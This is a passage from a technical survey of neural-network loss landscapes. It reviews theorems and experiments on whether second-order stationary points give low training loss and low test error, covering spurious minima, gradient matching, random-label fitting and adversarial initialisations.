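However small ε is, a region of nearby points also satisfies the approximate definition. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1.2, for example, the point where all three weights are 0.05 satisfies it, although the loss there is 0.4999. Noisy gradient descent may well drift away from such a point in practice, but stopping there would be consistent with Jin and colleagues' theorem.

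Kawaguchi also extended the result to ReLU networks by assuming that each path is switched on at random, independently of the inputs and weights, and averaging the output over this randomness before computing the loss. This averaging makes the network linear, so the extension does not address the non-linearity.

### A network for which the premise is a theorem

Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, prove the full premise for one kind of non-linear network. It has d inputs and r hidden units that square what they receive:

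y = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)²

Half of the output weights aᵢ are fixed at 1 and half at −1, and training changes only the vectors wᵢ. The loss is a quarter of the mean squared error. Let δⱼ be the network's error on example j, meaning its output minus the correct value, and let

M = (1/n) Σ δⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ

If r is at least 2d + 2, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is minus the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of M.

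There must be negative curvature unless M is zero. At least d + 1 of the units have a positive output weight, and any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent. So there are numbers zᵢ, whose squares add up to 1, for which Σ zᵢwᵢ = 0. If each of these wᵢ moves by szᵢu, where u is a unit vector and s is small, the first-order changes in the output cancel, leaving an increase of s²(u·x)² on every input x. This changes the loss by ½s²uᵀMu, up to a term in s⁴. The same move among the units with negative output weights changes it by −½s²uᵀMu. When M is nonzero, some choice of u makes one of these moves lower the loss.

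A point without negative curvature must therefore have M = 0. If the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ are linearly independent, that forces every error δⱼ to be zero. Up to d(d+1)/2 examples in general position meet this condition. The approximate version is that if no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −ε, then

f(w) ≤ ndε²/(4σ²)

where σ is a number that gets smaller as the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ come closer to being dependent. (Here ε is the tolerance on the curvature itself.) The gradient does not appear in the condition at all.

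With 100 inputs, for instance, 202 hidden units are enough to fit 5,050 training examples, which is four weights per example. Ge and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of the weights and show that gradient descent with occasional noise then brings the training loss below any chosen level in a polynomial number of steps. The first two premises are theorems for this network. A three-layer version with a fixed, random first layer can fit larger training sets.

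The theorem holds for any labels, including random ones that no network could predict on new data. Low training loss at second-order stationary points therefore does not guarantee low test error, and Ge and colleagues leave generalisation as an open problem.

### Spurious minima at any width

Units that square their input are unusual, and the corresponding claim is false for common units. A well-known theorem stated that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, and at least as many units as training examples, has no spurious local minima under the squared loss. Ding and colleagues tried to extend it to deeper networks. They proved a version for one data point and then for two, but the proof failed for three, and that failure led them to a counterexample.

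Their main result covers every smooth activation function that has some curvature, including the sigmoid and tanh. For almost any set of inputs, there are target outputs that give the training loss a spurious local minimum. This is true at any depth and width, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two units.

The result has two limits. A mild one is that the number of examples must be large compared with the square of the input dimension, whereas the theorem of Ge and colleagues allows at most about half that square. The more important limit is that the construction uses targets so special that randomly chosen outputs would almost never match them. Ding and colleagues remove this second limit only for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, a single input and at least five examples.

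They say these results don't imply that wide networks are hard to train. The results do undermine the explanation that extra width helps because it eliminates bad local minima. The premise that second-order stationary points have low loss would be useful mainly for predicting, before training starts, that a run will succeed. It matters less once the run is finished, because anyone can then compute the training loss.

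### Spurious minima with unlimited data

All of these results concern the loss on a fixed training set. One might hope that bad minima are a product of awkward samples and would vanish with enough data. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tested this in a setting with no sample at all. A "teacher" network with k ReLU units produces the correct outputs, and a "student" network with n units learns to match it. The student minimises the population loss

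F(w) = ½E[(Σ max(0, wᵢ·x) − Σ max(0, vⱼ·x))²]

where the vⱼ are the teacher's weight vectors, which are perpendicular and of length one, and x is a standard normal input. If n = k, the student can reach a loss of zero by copying the teacher.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero and selected the runs where the loss was still well above zero. They then verified by computer, with guaranteed precision, that at each of these points the Hessian had only positive eigenvalues and the third derivatives were too small to undo their effect. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. This proved that spurious minima exist for every width from 6 to 20 with n = k. In high dimensions, the same is true for nearly all teachers with random weights.

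They also counted how often gradient descent ended at such a minimum, in 1,000 runs for each pair of sizes.

| Teacher units | Trapped, equal width | Trapped, one extra student unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra units, and up to 20 student units in total, no run got trapped.

At the minimum for six units, five student units nearly match five of the teacher's. The sixth points the wrong way, with a component of −0.60 along the remaining teacher vector, and each of the other five has a component of 0.31 along it. Since max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|, reversing a unit's direction changes the sign of its z part but not its |z| part. The z parts add across units, so the other five can make up the difference. Here the six components add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's 1.

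In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli found that the whole collection of minima follows this pattern. The population loss depends on the weights only through the dot products between student vectors and between student and teacher vectors. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) therefore reduces to a set of equations for these dot products, and the equations are the same for any number of inputs.

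Huang and colleagues sort the minima into families by the number of reversed units, which are student units that point against their teacher vector. If the reversed units all behave alike, and the remaining units all behave alike, the equal-width case reduces to 11 equations in 11 unknowns. Solving these for each number of reversed units gives a predicted loss for each family.

They then ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with 17 teacher units. With 17 student units, the final losses clustered at separate levels close to the predicted ones. With 19 student units, nearly all the final losses were close to zero. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each family. The family with zero reversed units is the global minimum.

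| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The 99.63% figure is somewhat uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists a 77.50% success rate for plain gradient descent with 19 units. Safran and Shamir's runs fit the higher figure better, since two extra units were always enough in those runs.

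Adding one unit to the student removes the family of minima with one reversed unit but not the families with more, and runs ended with four reversed units slightly more often than before. Huang and colleagues took minima from the equal-width case, added an idle unit and slightly perturbed the weights. The student then escaped, whereas without the extra unit it returned to the minimum. The minima that remain with 18 units are new arrangements that use the extra unit, so an analysis of the old minima would miss them. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) had already proved that adding two neurons removes several symmetric families of minima, and that one neuron is enough for one family.

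Huang and colleagues call a student overparameterised when it has more units than its teacher, the function it has to learn. This definition does not depend on the number of training examples, which is unlimited here. Stochastic gradient descent that uses a fresh example at every step follows the same equations when its learning rate is small enough, so its noise does not let it escape these minima.

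A local minimum can therefore have a population loss well above the lowest achievable value even with unlimited data. The student trains on the population loss itself, so there is no generalisation gap. The minima also curve upward in every direction, so no stricter second-order test would reject them. With a large enough finite sample, the training loss should have minima close to these.

The minima Safran and Shamir found had an average loss of 0.025 with six units and 0.033 with twenty. A student that always predicted the teacher's average output would have a loss of 1.02 and 3.41, respectively. The students at these minima therefore leave about 2.4% and 1% of the variation in the teacher's output unexplained. They could have matched the teacher perfectly, so they fall far short of the best possible result, but this would count as a good fit in many applications.

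## When a second-order stationary point is provably good on new data

For a few models, theorems guarantee that a second-order stationary point of the training loss also has low loss on new data. The most general approach requires a lot of data. With enough examples, the training loss f has nearly the same slope and curvature as the population loss F at every setting of the weights. If F has no bad second-order stationary points, then neither does f, so any second-order stationary point of f that an algorithm finds will also do well on new examples.

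### Why close values are not enough

Classical statistics gives conditions under which f(w) is close to F(w) for all weights w at once. This limits the generalisation gap but barely constrains the stationary points of f. For example, F(x) = x² and f(x) = x² + 0.001 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.001. But the sine term has slopes of up to 1 and curvatures of up to 1,000, so f has about 160 local minima between −0.5 and 0.5, while F has one.

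Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, therefore compared the derivatives of f and F. They restrict the p weights to a ball of fixed radius and make three main assumptions about the loss on a random example:

- In every direction, its gradient strays from the mean no more than a normal variable with standard deviation τ would.
- Its curvature in every direction also rarely strays far from the mean, on a scale of τ².
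- Its Hessian changes at a rate whose average over examples is at most polynomial in p.

Under these assumptions there is a constant C such that, if n ≥ Cp log p, the following very probably holds at every w in the ball:

‖∇f(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ τ√(Cp log n / n)

‖∇²f(w) − ∇²F(w)‖ ≤ τ²√(Cp log n / n)

The second line bounds the difference in curvature between f and F in every direction. An approximate second-order stationary point of f is therefore also one of F, with a somewhat looser tolerance.

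The factor p appears because the bound must hold at all weights at once. At one fixed w, the error in the gradient is an average of n independent errors, so it shrinks like 1/√n. To extend this to the whole ball, the proof lays a grid over it. A grid with spacing s in a ball of radius r has roughly (r/s)^p points, and ruling out a large error at all of them introduces a factor of about p log(r/s), the logarithm of that number. The bound on how fast the Hessian changes controls the error between grid points.

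Mei and colleagues also show that, with enough data, the stationary points of f and F correspond one to one. They assume that wherever the gradient of F is small, every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least η in absolute value. Matched points have the same number of negative Hessian eigenvalues, so minima correspond to minima and saddles to saddles. The distance between matched points is at most (2τ/η)√(Cp log n / n).

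The case of a single weight shows why the eigenvalues must stay away from zero. When they do, the slope of F crosses zero at a rate of at least η near a stationary point, so shifting the slope by a small δ moves the crossing by at most about δ/η and cannot remove it. But the slope of x³/3 is x², which touches zero without crossing it. Adding δ to this slope removes the stationary point, and subtracting δ splits it into two, a local maximum at −√δ and a new local minimum at √δ.

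The theorem transfers the shape of F to f, so a guarantee also needs a proof that F has a good shape. Mei and colleagues prove this for three simple models. One amounts to a single sigmoid unit, where the label is 1 with probability σ(w·x) and the loss is the squared error. With d inputs and n examples, where n is at least a constant times d log d, f has exactly one local minimum, which lies within about √(d log n / n) of the true weights. Gradient descent with a small enough step converges to this minimum exponentially fast from a wide range of starting points. For this model, a second-order argument about the training loss therefore gives a guarantee about new data.

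### Ten million weights and 50,000 images

For a network with ten million weights, p log p is about 161 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even with C = 1 the theorem requires about 3,200 times as many images as CIFAR-10 has.

The matching also fails for a more basic reason if the network fits its data exactly. By the theorem, the Hessian of f has no zero eigenvalues at stationary points. But with a squared loss and ten outputs per image, the Hessian at an exact fit is a sum of 500,000 rank-one matrices, so at least 9.5 million of its ten million eigenvalues are zero.

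Mei and colleagues have a version of their result that allows more weights than examples. It assumes that only s of the true weights are nonzero and adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The number of examples then has to exceed s rather than p, up to logarithmic factors. But they apply this version only to the single sigmoid unit and to a robust form of linear regression.

*Understanding Generalization and Optimization Performance of Deep CNNs* (Zhou and Feng, 2018) extended the matching to deep convolutional networks with sigmoid units and bounded weights. The distance between partners again shrinks like the square root of the ratio of the number of weights to n. In this example, that square root is about 14 before any constants. The matching covers only non-degenerate stationary points, and Zhou and Feng acknowledge that deep networks have degenerate saddles. Safran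 and Shamir showed that F itself can have spurious local minima, so a matched minimum can also be a bad one.

### Bounds that do not count weights

Since the factor p comes from the grid, a proof without a grid might avoid it. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, found such a proof for smooth models whose loss depends on w only through the number w·x. The gradient on one example is then a multiple of the input x. If n vectors of length at most R get random signs, their average typically has length at most R/√n in any number of dimensions. Foster and colleagues use this to show that the largest difference between ∇f and ∇F shrinks like 1/√n. The constant depends on R and on the maximum length B allowed for the weight vector, but not on the number of weights.

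They combine this with an assumption about F known as gradient domination:

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ μ‖∇F(w)‖^α

Here w* minimises F, μ is a positive constant and α is between 1 and 2. For example, the function x² satisfies this assumption with α = 2 and μ = ¼. Under the assumption, if the gradients of f and F are close, weights with a small training gradient have a population loss close to the lowest possible.

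This argument doesn't need curvature because gradient domination implies that every stationary point of F is a global minimum, so F has no saddles. The two-weight linear network with loss ½(ab − 1)² violates this assumption because it has a saddle at the origin. Foster and colleagues list networks with one hidden layer among the models known to satisfy gradient domination, but they add that it sometimes holds only locally and usually needs assumptions about the data.

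The guarantee holds for the sigmoid unit, provided that the labels follow the model. Getting within ε of the lowest possible population loss then takes about 1/ε² or d/ε examples, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of inputs to the unit. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10 million, that is 10,000 examples instead of a billion, up to a constant. But the constant can be very large, because the proof relies on a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid, and the slope can be as low as 0.000045 if BR = 10.

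The improvement does not carry over to a single ReLU unit. Foster and colleagues consider the loss max(0, −y w·x) with labels y = ±1. The gradient on an example is −yx if the unit gets it wrong and zero if it gets it right, so a tiny change in w can switch the gradient between these two values. They prove that in the worst case the bound on the gradients must depend on dimension, like √(d/n). A bound without d is possible if few examples lie close to the boundary, but it can shrink very slowly. In their example it shrinks like n^(−1/12), which takes a trillion examples to reach 0.1.

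### Minima that exist only in the training loss

An algorithm can also deal with kinks and ripples by smoothing them out. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, assume that F is smooth and that the training loss f differs from it by at most ν at every point, so f may still have kinks and any number of shallow minima. Their algorithm runs noisy gradient descent on a smoothed loss, the average of f(w + z) over normal noise z with standard deviation σ in each direction. It needs only values of f, because the average of z(f(w + z) − f(w))/σ² is the gradient of the smoothed loss.

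With σ = 0.005, smoothing reduces the curvature of the ripple 0.001 sin(1000x) from 1,000 to about 0.004. It turns x² into x² + σ², which has the same shape.

Too much smoothing would blur F as well. With p weights, the curvature of the smoothed loss differs from that of F by up to about ρ√p σ + ν/σ², where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian of F changes. To end at an ε-second-order stationary point of F, the algorithm needs both terms to be at most about √(ρε). The first term then limits σ to about √(ε/(ρp)). With σ at that limit, the second term requires

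ν ≤ √(ε³/ρ)/p

up to a constant. The tolerance is thus about the drop in loss available at a saddle with curvature −√(ρε), divided by the number of weights. With ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and ten million weights, f and F may differ by only about 10⁻¹⁰.

Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm that makes a polynomial number of queries to the values of f can tolerate a larger error, up to logarithmic factors. With unlimited queries, the tolerance would rise to about √(ε³/ρ), which is 0.001 in this example.

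For a single ReLU unit with d normally distributed inputs and noisy labels, about d⁴/ε³ examples are enough for the method to find weights within ε of the true ones with at least constant probability. For 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹¹ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method ends at a second-order stationary point of the smoothed loss, so the result does not apply to ordinary training on f.

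### Networks for which all the steps hold

The network of squaring units from Ge and colleagues is an example with more weights than data. Its output on an input x is xᵀAx for some symmetric matrix A. Let δⱼ be its error on the j-th of n training examples, and let M = (1/n) Σ δⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ. When the network is wide enough, M is zero at every point without negative curvature. Suppose the correct outputs also have the form xᵀA*x for some symmetric matrix A*. Then δⱼ = xⱼᵀ(A − A*)xⱼ, so the trace of M(A − A*) is (1/n) Σ δⱼ². Since M is zero at these points, this sum is zero, and so is every training error.

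Whether the network is also right on new inputs depends on the number of training examples. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, studied this for squaring units whose output weights are all 1. With d inputs, A has d(d+1)/2 separate entries, and each example gives one linear equation for them. With at least that many examples from a continuous distribution, the equations have only one solution, so every setting of the weights with zero training loss also has zero population loss, however wide the network is. With fewer examples, some settings fit the training data perfectly but are wrong on new data.

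The upper half of this result also holds for Ge and colleagues' network, because its output is linear in A too. With 100 inputs and 202 hidden units, 5,050 examples are enough for every second-order stationary point of the training loss to have zero population loss, even though the network has four weights per example. Counting weights is misleading because many settings of the weights give the same A. The argument depends on the correct outputs being a quadratic function of the input.

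Gamarnik and colleagues also note that an earlier theorem ruled out spurious local minima for similar networks, but only when the number of examples was below a small multiple of d². That is below their own threshold, so reaching a global minimum with so few examples does not guarantee anything about new data.

### Penalties that limit the weights

For other networks, the known theorems limit the generalisation gap by adding a penalty on the weights, whereas some other guarantees use flatness. Bai and Lee (2020), in *Beyond Linearization*, consider one hidden layer of m units with a smooth activation, such as the cube of the ReLU. The output weights stay fixed at 1 or −1, and the network divides its output by √m. Training moves the input weights of each unit r away from their random starting values by a vector wᵣ.

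When the moves wᵣ are small, the change in the output is roughly a linear part plus a quadratic part in the wᵣ. Bai and Lee multiply each wᵣ by a random sign, which makes the linear part average to zero and leaves the quadratic part unchanged because (−1)² = 1. If the moves have length about m^(−1/4), the quadratic part has size about 1 and the linear part about m^(−1/4). A wide network of this kind therefore behaves much like a network of squaring units.

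The loss they minimise is the training loss averaged over the random signs, plus λ‖W‖⁸, where ‖W‖ is the fourth root of Σ‖wᵣ‖⁴. Suppose some quadratic model with norm at most B has a training loss of at most OPT. If m is larger than a certain polynomial in the number of inputs, B and 1/ε, then for a suitable λ every second-order stationary point has

- a penalised loss of at most (1 + γ)OPT + ε, where γ is a positive constant chosen in advance
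- a norm ‖W‖ of at most a constant times B.

The bound on the norm extends this result to new data. Bai and Lee show that, for inputs of length one, the expected generalisation gap is at most about B²/√n, up to logarithmic factors, plus terms that vanish as the network gets wider. The expected population loss at any second-order stationary point is therefore at most about (1 + γ)OPT + ε + B²/√n. With random labels, a low OPT would require a large B, so the bound correctly does not guarantee good predictions.

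In one example, the correct answer is the product of two of d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1, with some noise. About d/ε² examples are enough for this network, while a network that stays close to its linear approximation needs at least on the order of d². But the network must be very wide. One term in the bound shrinks only like m^(−1/4) as the width m grows, so bringing that term down to 0.01 takes 100 million hidden units even if all the constants are 1.

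Liang, Sun and Srikant (2021), in *Achieving Small Test Error in Mildly Overparameterized Neural Networks*, need only n + 1 hidden units if the network is fully connected. A convolutional network, in which each unit sees only a patch of the input, needs n + 1 units for each patch position. They train both layers of a ReLU network g(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) on labels y = ±1, with the loss

Σ ℓ(−yᵢg(xᵢ)) + ½ Σ λⱼ(aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²)

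where ℓ is a smooth increasing function such as ln(1 + eᶻ). The penalties λⱼ lie between λ₀/2 and λ₀ and avoid a negligible set of bad choices. The inputs have length at most one. The main assumption is that some ReLU network h separates the classes with a margin, so that yᵢh(xᵢ) ≥ γ. In h, each unit's input weights have length one, and the absolute output weights add up to one. Liang and colleagues allow some exceptions to the margin, but the argument is simpler without them.

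With more hidden units than examples, at least one unit has all its weights equal to zero at any local minimum. Suppose this idle unit gets input weights su and output weight s or −s, where u has length one and s is small. With the better choice of sign, the loss changes by about

s²(λⱼ − |Σ ℓ′ᵢyᵢ max(0, u·xᵢ)|)

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of ℓ at example i. At a local minimum this cannot be negative, so the sum is at most λ₀ in absolute value for every u. The separating network h is a weighted combination of such units, so Σ ℓ′ᵢyᵢh(xᵢ) is also at most λ₀. Every term in this last sum is at least zero, and each misclassified example contributes at least ℓ′(0)γ. The share of training examples that the network gets wrong is therefore at most

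λ₀/(ℓ′(0)γn)

With ℓ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), λ₀ = √n, a margin of 0.1 and 50,000 examples, this is about 9%.

The penalty also limits the size of the weights, which gives a bound on the test error. With λ₀ = √n ln n, the main term in that bound is a constant times ln n/(γ√n). For the same 50,000 examples and margin, the fraction is 0.48, and the constant is unspecified. The theorem therefore gives no useful figure for a dataset of this size, but its bound goes to zero as the dataset grows.

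The idle unit is at a kink of the ReLU, where the loss has no Hessian, so Liang and colleagues' theorem covers local minima and certain other points that satisfy the same inequality. Their algorithm for finding such a point alternates between gradient descent on the size of each unit and a search, which ordinary training doesn't include, for a direction in which to restart an idle unit. The search takes polynomial time for convolutional networks with small patches, but for fully connected networks this result requires an extra assumption about the data.

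### Bad minima that more data does not remove

Kinks can cause trouble even when the population loss is benign and the number of examples is unlimited. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, prove this for robust phase retrieval. The task is to recover a vector x* of length one, up to its sign, from n measurements (aᵢ·x*)², where the aᵢ are random normal vectors. The training loss is

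f(x) = (1/n) Σ |(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·x*)²|

The population loss is zero at x* and −x*, its only local minima. Its other stationary points are the origin and a sphere of strict saddles with radius 0.44 in the subspace perpendicular to x*. But for every fixed dimension d ≥ 4, the probability that f has a spurious local minimum approaches a limit above 0.136 as n grows. The expected number of such minima grows at least as fast as n^(d/2−1), which is n⁴ when d = 10.

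The spurious minima in the proof lie close to the sphere of saddles, where the population loss is about 0.94. The loss at the origin is 1, so a method that stopped at one of these minima would have learned almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues explain the mechanism with the function

−t² + c|t|

where c is the average of n standard normal numbers. The population version is −t², which has a maximum at zero. However large n is, c is positive with probability one half. When it is, the function rises at rate c on both sides of zero before −t² takes over. It therefore has a local minimum at zero, surrounded by a barrier of height c²/4 at a distance of c/2. With n = 10,000, a typical positive c is 0.01, and the barrier is 0.000025 high at a distance of 0.005. More data makes the barrier lower and narrower but no less likely to exist.

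Away from zero, the slopes of the two functions differ by only |c|, so the gradients get closer as n grows, but the Hessians do not because the slope jumps by 2c at zero. Replacing |t| with √(t² + h²) fixes this by rounding off the kink. The second derivative at zero is then c/h − 2, so zero is a minimum only if c is at least 2h. With h = 0.01, the chance of this is about 2% at n = 10,000 and practically zero at a million. Wang and colleagues likewise cite a proof that a smoothed version of the phase retrieval loss has a benign training landscape.

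In experiments with four dimensions and 12 to 64 measurements, more than half of the random problems had a spurious minimum. In 100 dimensions, a noisy descent method started near the sphere of saddles recovered x* much more often once there were about four measurements per dimension, and recovery rates were high with enough measurements. So the algorithm can succeed even when bad minima exist, but a benign landscape cannot then be the reason for its success. The theorem covers only noiseless normal measurements, not ReLU networks, although their training losses also have kinks.

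### A stationary point where nothing has been learned

A loss can also be very hard to minimise even if it has no bad local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues study tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026). Each node of the tree applies a trainable function, linear in each input separately, and passes the result up the tree. A chain of such nodes is a deep linear network. A branching tree can also compute logical formulas in which each variable appears once.

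Furman and colleagues study the population loss under squared error, for any target that the network can represent exactly. They prove that a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that compute the same function. If the starting weights are minimal in this sense, they stay so under gradient flow. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They call this landscape benign in a weaker sense than usual, because its saddles need not be strict.

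These networks can represent parity, which is whether the number of ones among k bits is odd. A classical theorem says that no method that sees only approximate averages over the data can learn every parity function on subsets of the bits in polynomially many steps. Full-batch gradient descent is such a method under the standard model. Since the earlier theorem rules out one kind of bad minimum, Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles may make parity functions hard to learn.

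Furman and colleagues give an example for the parity of all k bits, where k is a power of two and at least four. When every weight is ½, the network gives both answers a score of ½ on every input, which is no better than guessing. Its loss is 1/8, and the lowest possible loss is zero. They prove that this is a stationary point, and that moving a small distance s from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times s^(k/2+1). With 16 bits and s = 0.1, this bound is a constant times 10⁻⁹. The exponent is always at least three, so no direction has negative curvature. The point is therefore an exact second-order stationary point of the population loss, so more data would not remove it.

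## Why equal training loss does not mean equal test error

The third premise is that low training loss at a second-order stationary point means low test error. It holds in a few special models, but the theorems for them also assume enough data, a simple target or a limit on the weights. Without such assumptions, the premise fails even for a model with two weights.

### Two weights and one training example

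Suppose the correct output for an input x = (x₁, x₂) is simply x₁. A linear model predicts w·x, so the true weights are (1, 0). The inputs are standard normal, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the training loss is

f(w) = ½(w₁ − 1)²

This is zero at every point (1, t). The gradient is zero there too, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so each of these points is a second-order stationary point and a global minimum. On a new input, the model at (1, t) is wrong by tx₂, so its population loss is

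F(1, t) = ½E[(tx₂)²] = t²/2

The population loss is therefore 0 at t = 0 and 50 at t = 10. If we use the sign of the output to predict the sign of x₁, the model gets a fraction arctan(t)/π of new inputs wrong. This error rate is 0 at t = 0 and 46.8% at t = 10, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The Hessian is the same at both points, so no measure computed from it alone can distinguish them. Higher derivatives are also the same, because f does not depend on w₂. Distinguishing the points requires other information, such as the length of the weight vector or more data. A second example with input (0, 1) and label 0 would leave (1, 0) as the only minimum.

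*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) points out that in any linear model with more weights than examples, all interpolating solutions have the same Hessian. The Hessian is (1/n)XᵀBX, where the rows of X are the training inputs and B is a diagonal matrix holding the second derivative of each example's loss with respect to the output. All interpolating solutions give the same outputs on the training examples, so they share the same B.

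Wu, Zhu and E (2017) note in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* that a deep network's Hessian can vary from one interpolating solution to another, so some measure of curvature might still predict test error. But the second-order condition only rules out negative eigenvalues of the Hessian. A loss that is never negative has a global minimum wherever it is zero, so every setting of the weights with zero training loss meets the condition, provided the loss has a Hessian there.

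### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and their co-authors trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the correct labels and once with a random label for each training image, keeping the learning-rate schedule and other settings the same. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights and were trained on 50,000 images.

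| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy but only 0.11% test accuracy, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

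A guarantee of low training loss that holds for all labels, such as the theorem of Ge and colleagues on squaring units, also holds for random labels. With random labels from ten classes, the test error is about 90%, so the guarantee alone cannot imply low test error. A proof of low test error must use an assumption that random labels violate.

*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that gradient descent can bring the training loss of very wide deep networks to zero, but it leaves the test loss as an open problem.

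Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, observe that such convergence proofs treat good and random labels alike, and they derive a bound that does not. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, inputs of length one, and gradient descent from a small random start. Let H be the matrix with entries

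Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ(π − θᵢⱼ)/(2π)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between inputs xᵢ and xⱼ. If the network is wide enough, its population loss after training is at most about

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n)

where y is the vector of training labels and the loss changes no faster than the output does. Take two inputs with xᵢ·xⱼ = 0.9. If both have the label 1, yᵀH⁻¹y is 2.3, but if one has the label −1, it is 17.5. Random labels often give similar inputs different labels, which makes the bound large. On MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that the measure clearly separates true labels from random ones.

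However, this bound does not support the premise, because it applies only to the network that gradient descent reaches from a particular kind of initialization. Other weights with zero training loss may have much higher test error. The convergence theorem behind the bound also requires a width that grows like n⁶, which is about 10²⁸ units for 50,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the random-label results count against the idea that training can only reach a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent. If that subset were simple enough, classical theory would guarantee a small gap between training and test error whatever the labels were. Since test error on random labels is high, training error would then have to be high too, but it was close to zero.

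There are still limits to what networks can fit in practice. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2024) found that standard training fits far fewer examples than a network has weights. It also found that the difference between how many correctly and incorrectly labelled examples a network can fit can predict generalisation. That difference depends on the labels, as any successful predictor of test error must.

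### The same training set and a different start

The random-label experiments change the training data. Someone could therefore restrict the premise to correctly labelled data and maintain that every close fit to such data has low test error. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested this by training on the correct labels from different starting weights. They built what they call an adversarial start as follows:

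1. Make several copies of every training image, and set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give each copy a random label.
3. Train the network from an ordinary random start until it fits these labels, or as nearly as it can.

The network was then trained from the resulting weights on the original images with their correct labels. The procedure that produced those weights uses the training images but not their correct labels, so it can be run without knowing the loss surface on which the network will later train.

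Liu and colleagues ran this experiment on four architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the similar but larger CINIC-10, and a subset of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels), repeating each setup five times. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fitted the correct labels perfectly in nearly every setup, and about as fast from either start. But the adversarial start lowered test accuracy by as much as 40% on CIFAR-100. The drop was smaller for DenseNet40 and grew with the number of randomly labelled copies.

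The ResNet18 experiments on CIFAR-10 also covered every combination of three common additions to plain SGD: data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped and flipped images; weight decay, which penalizes large weights; and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, adversarial start |
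|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The first row is a counterexample to the restricted premise. Both networks fit the same 50,000 correctly labelled images perfectly, but one misclassifies 15% of new images and the other 44%.

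Each addition alone closes most of the gap in test error, and any two together close nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that augmentation and penalties matter more than people had thought, because they change the loss surface far from its minima and make good solutions easier to find. The momentum result doesn't fit this explanation well, since momentum closes almost the whole gap on its own without changing the loss surface. One possible reason is step size. With their momentum setting of 0.9, a steady gradient moves the weights about ten times as far per step. Liu and colleagues note that a few steps with a very large learning rate might also help plain SGD escape a bad starting point.

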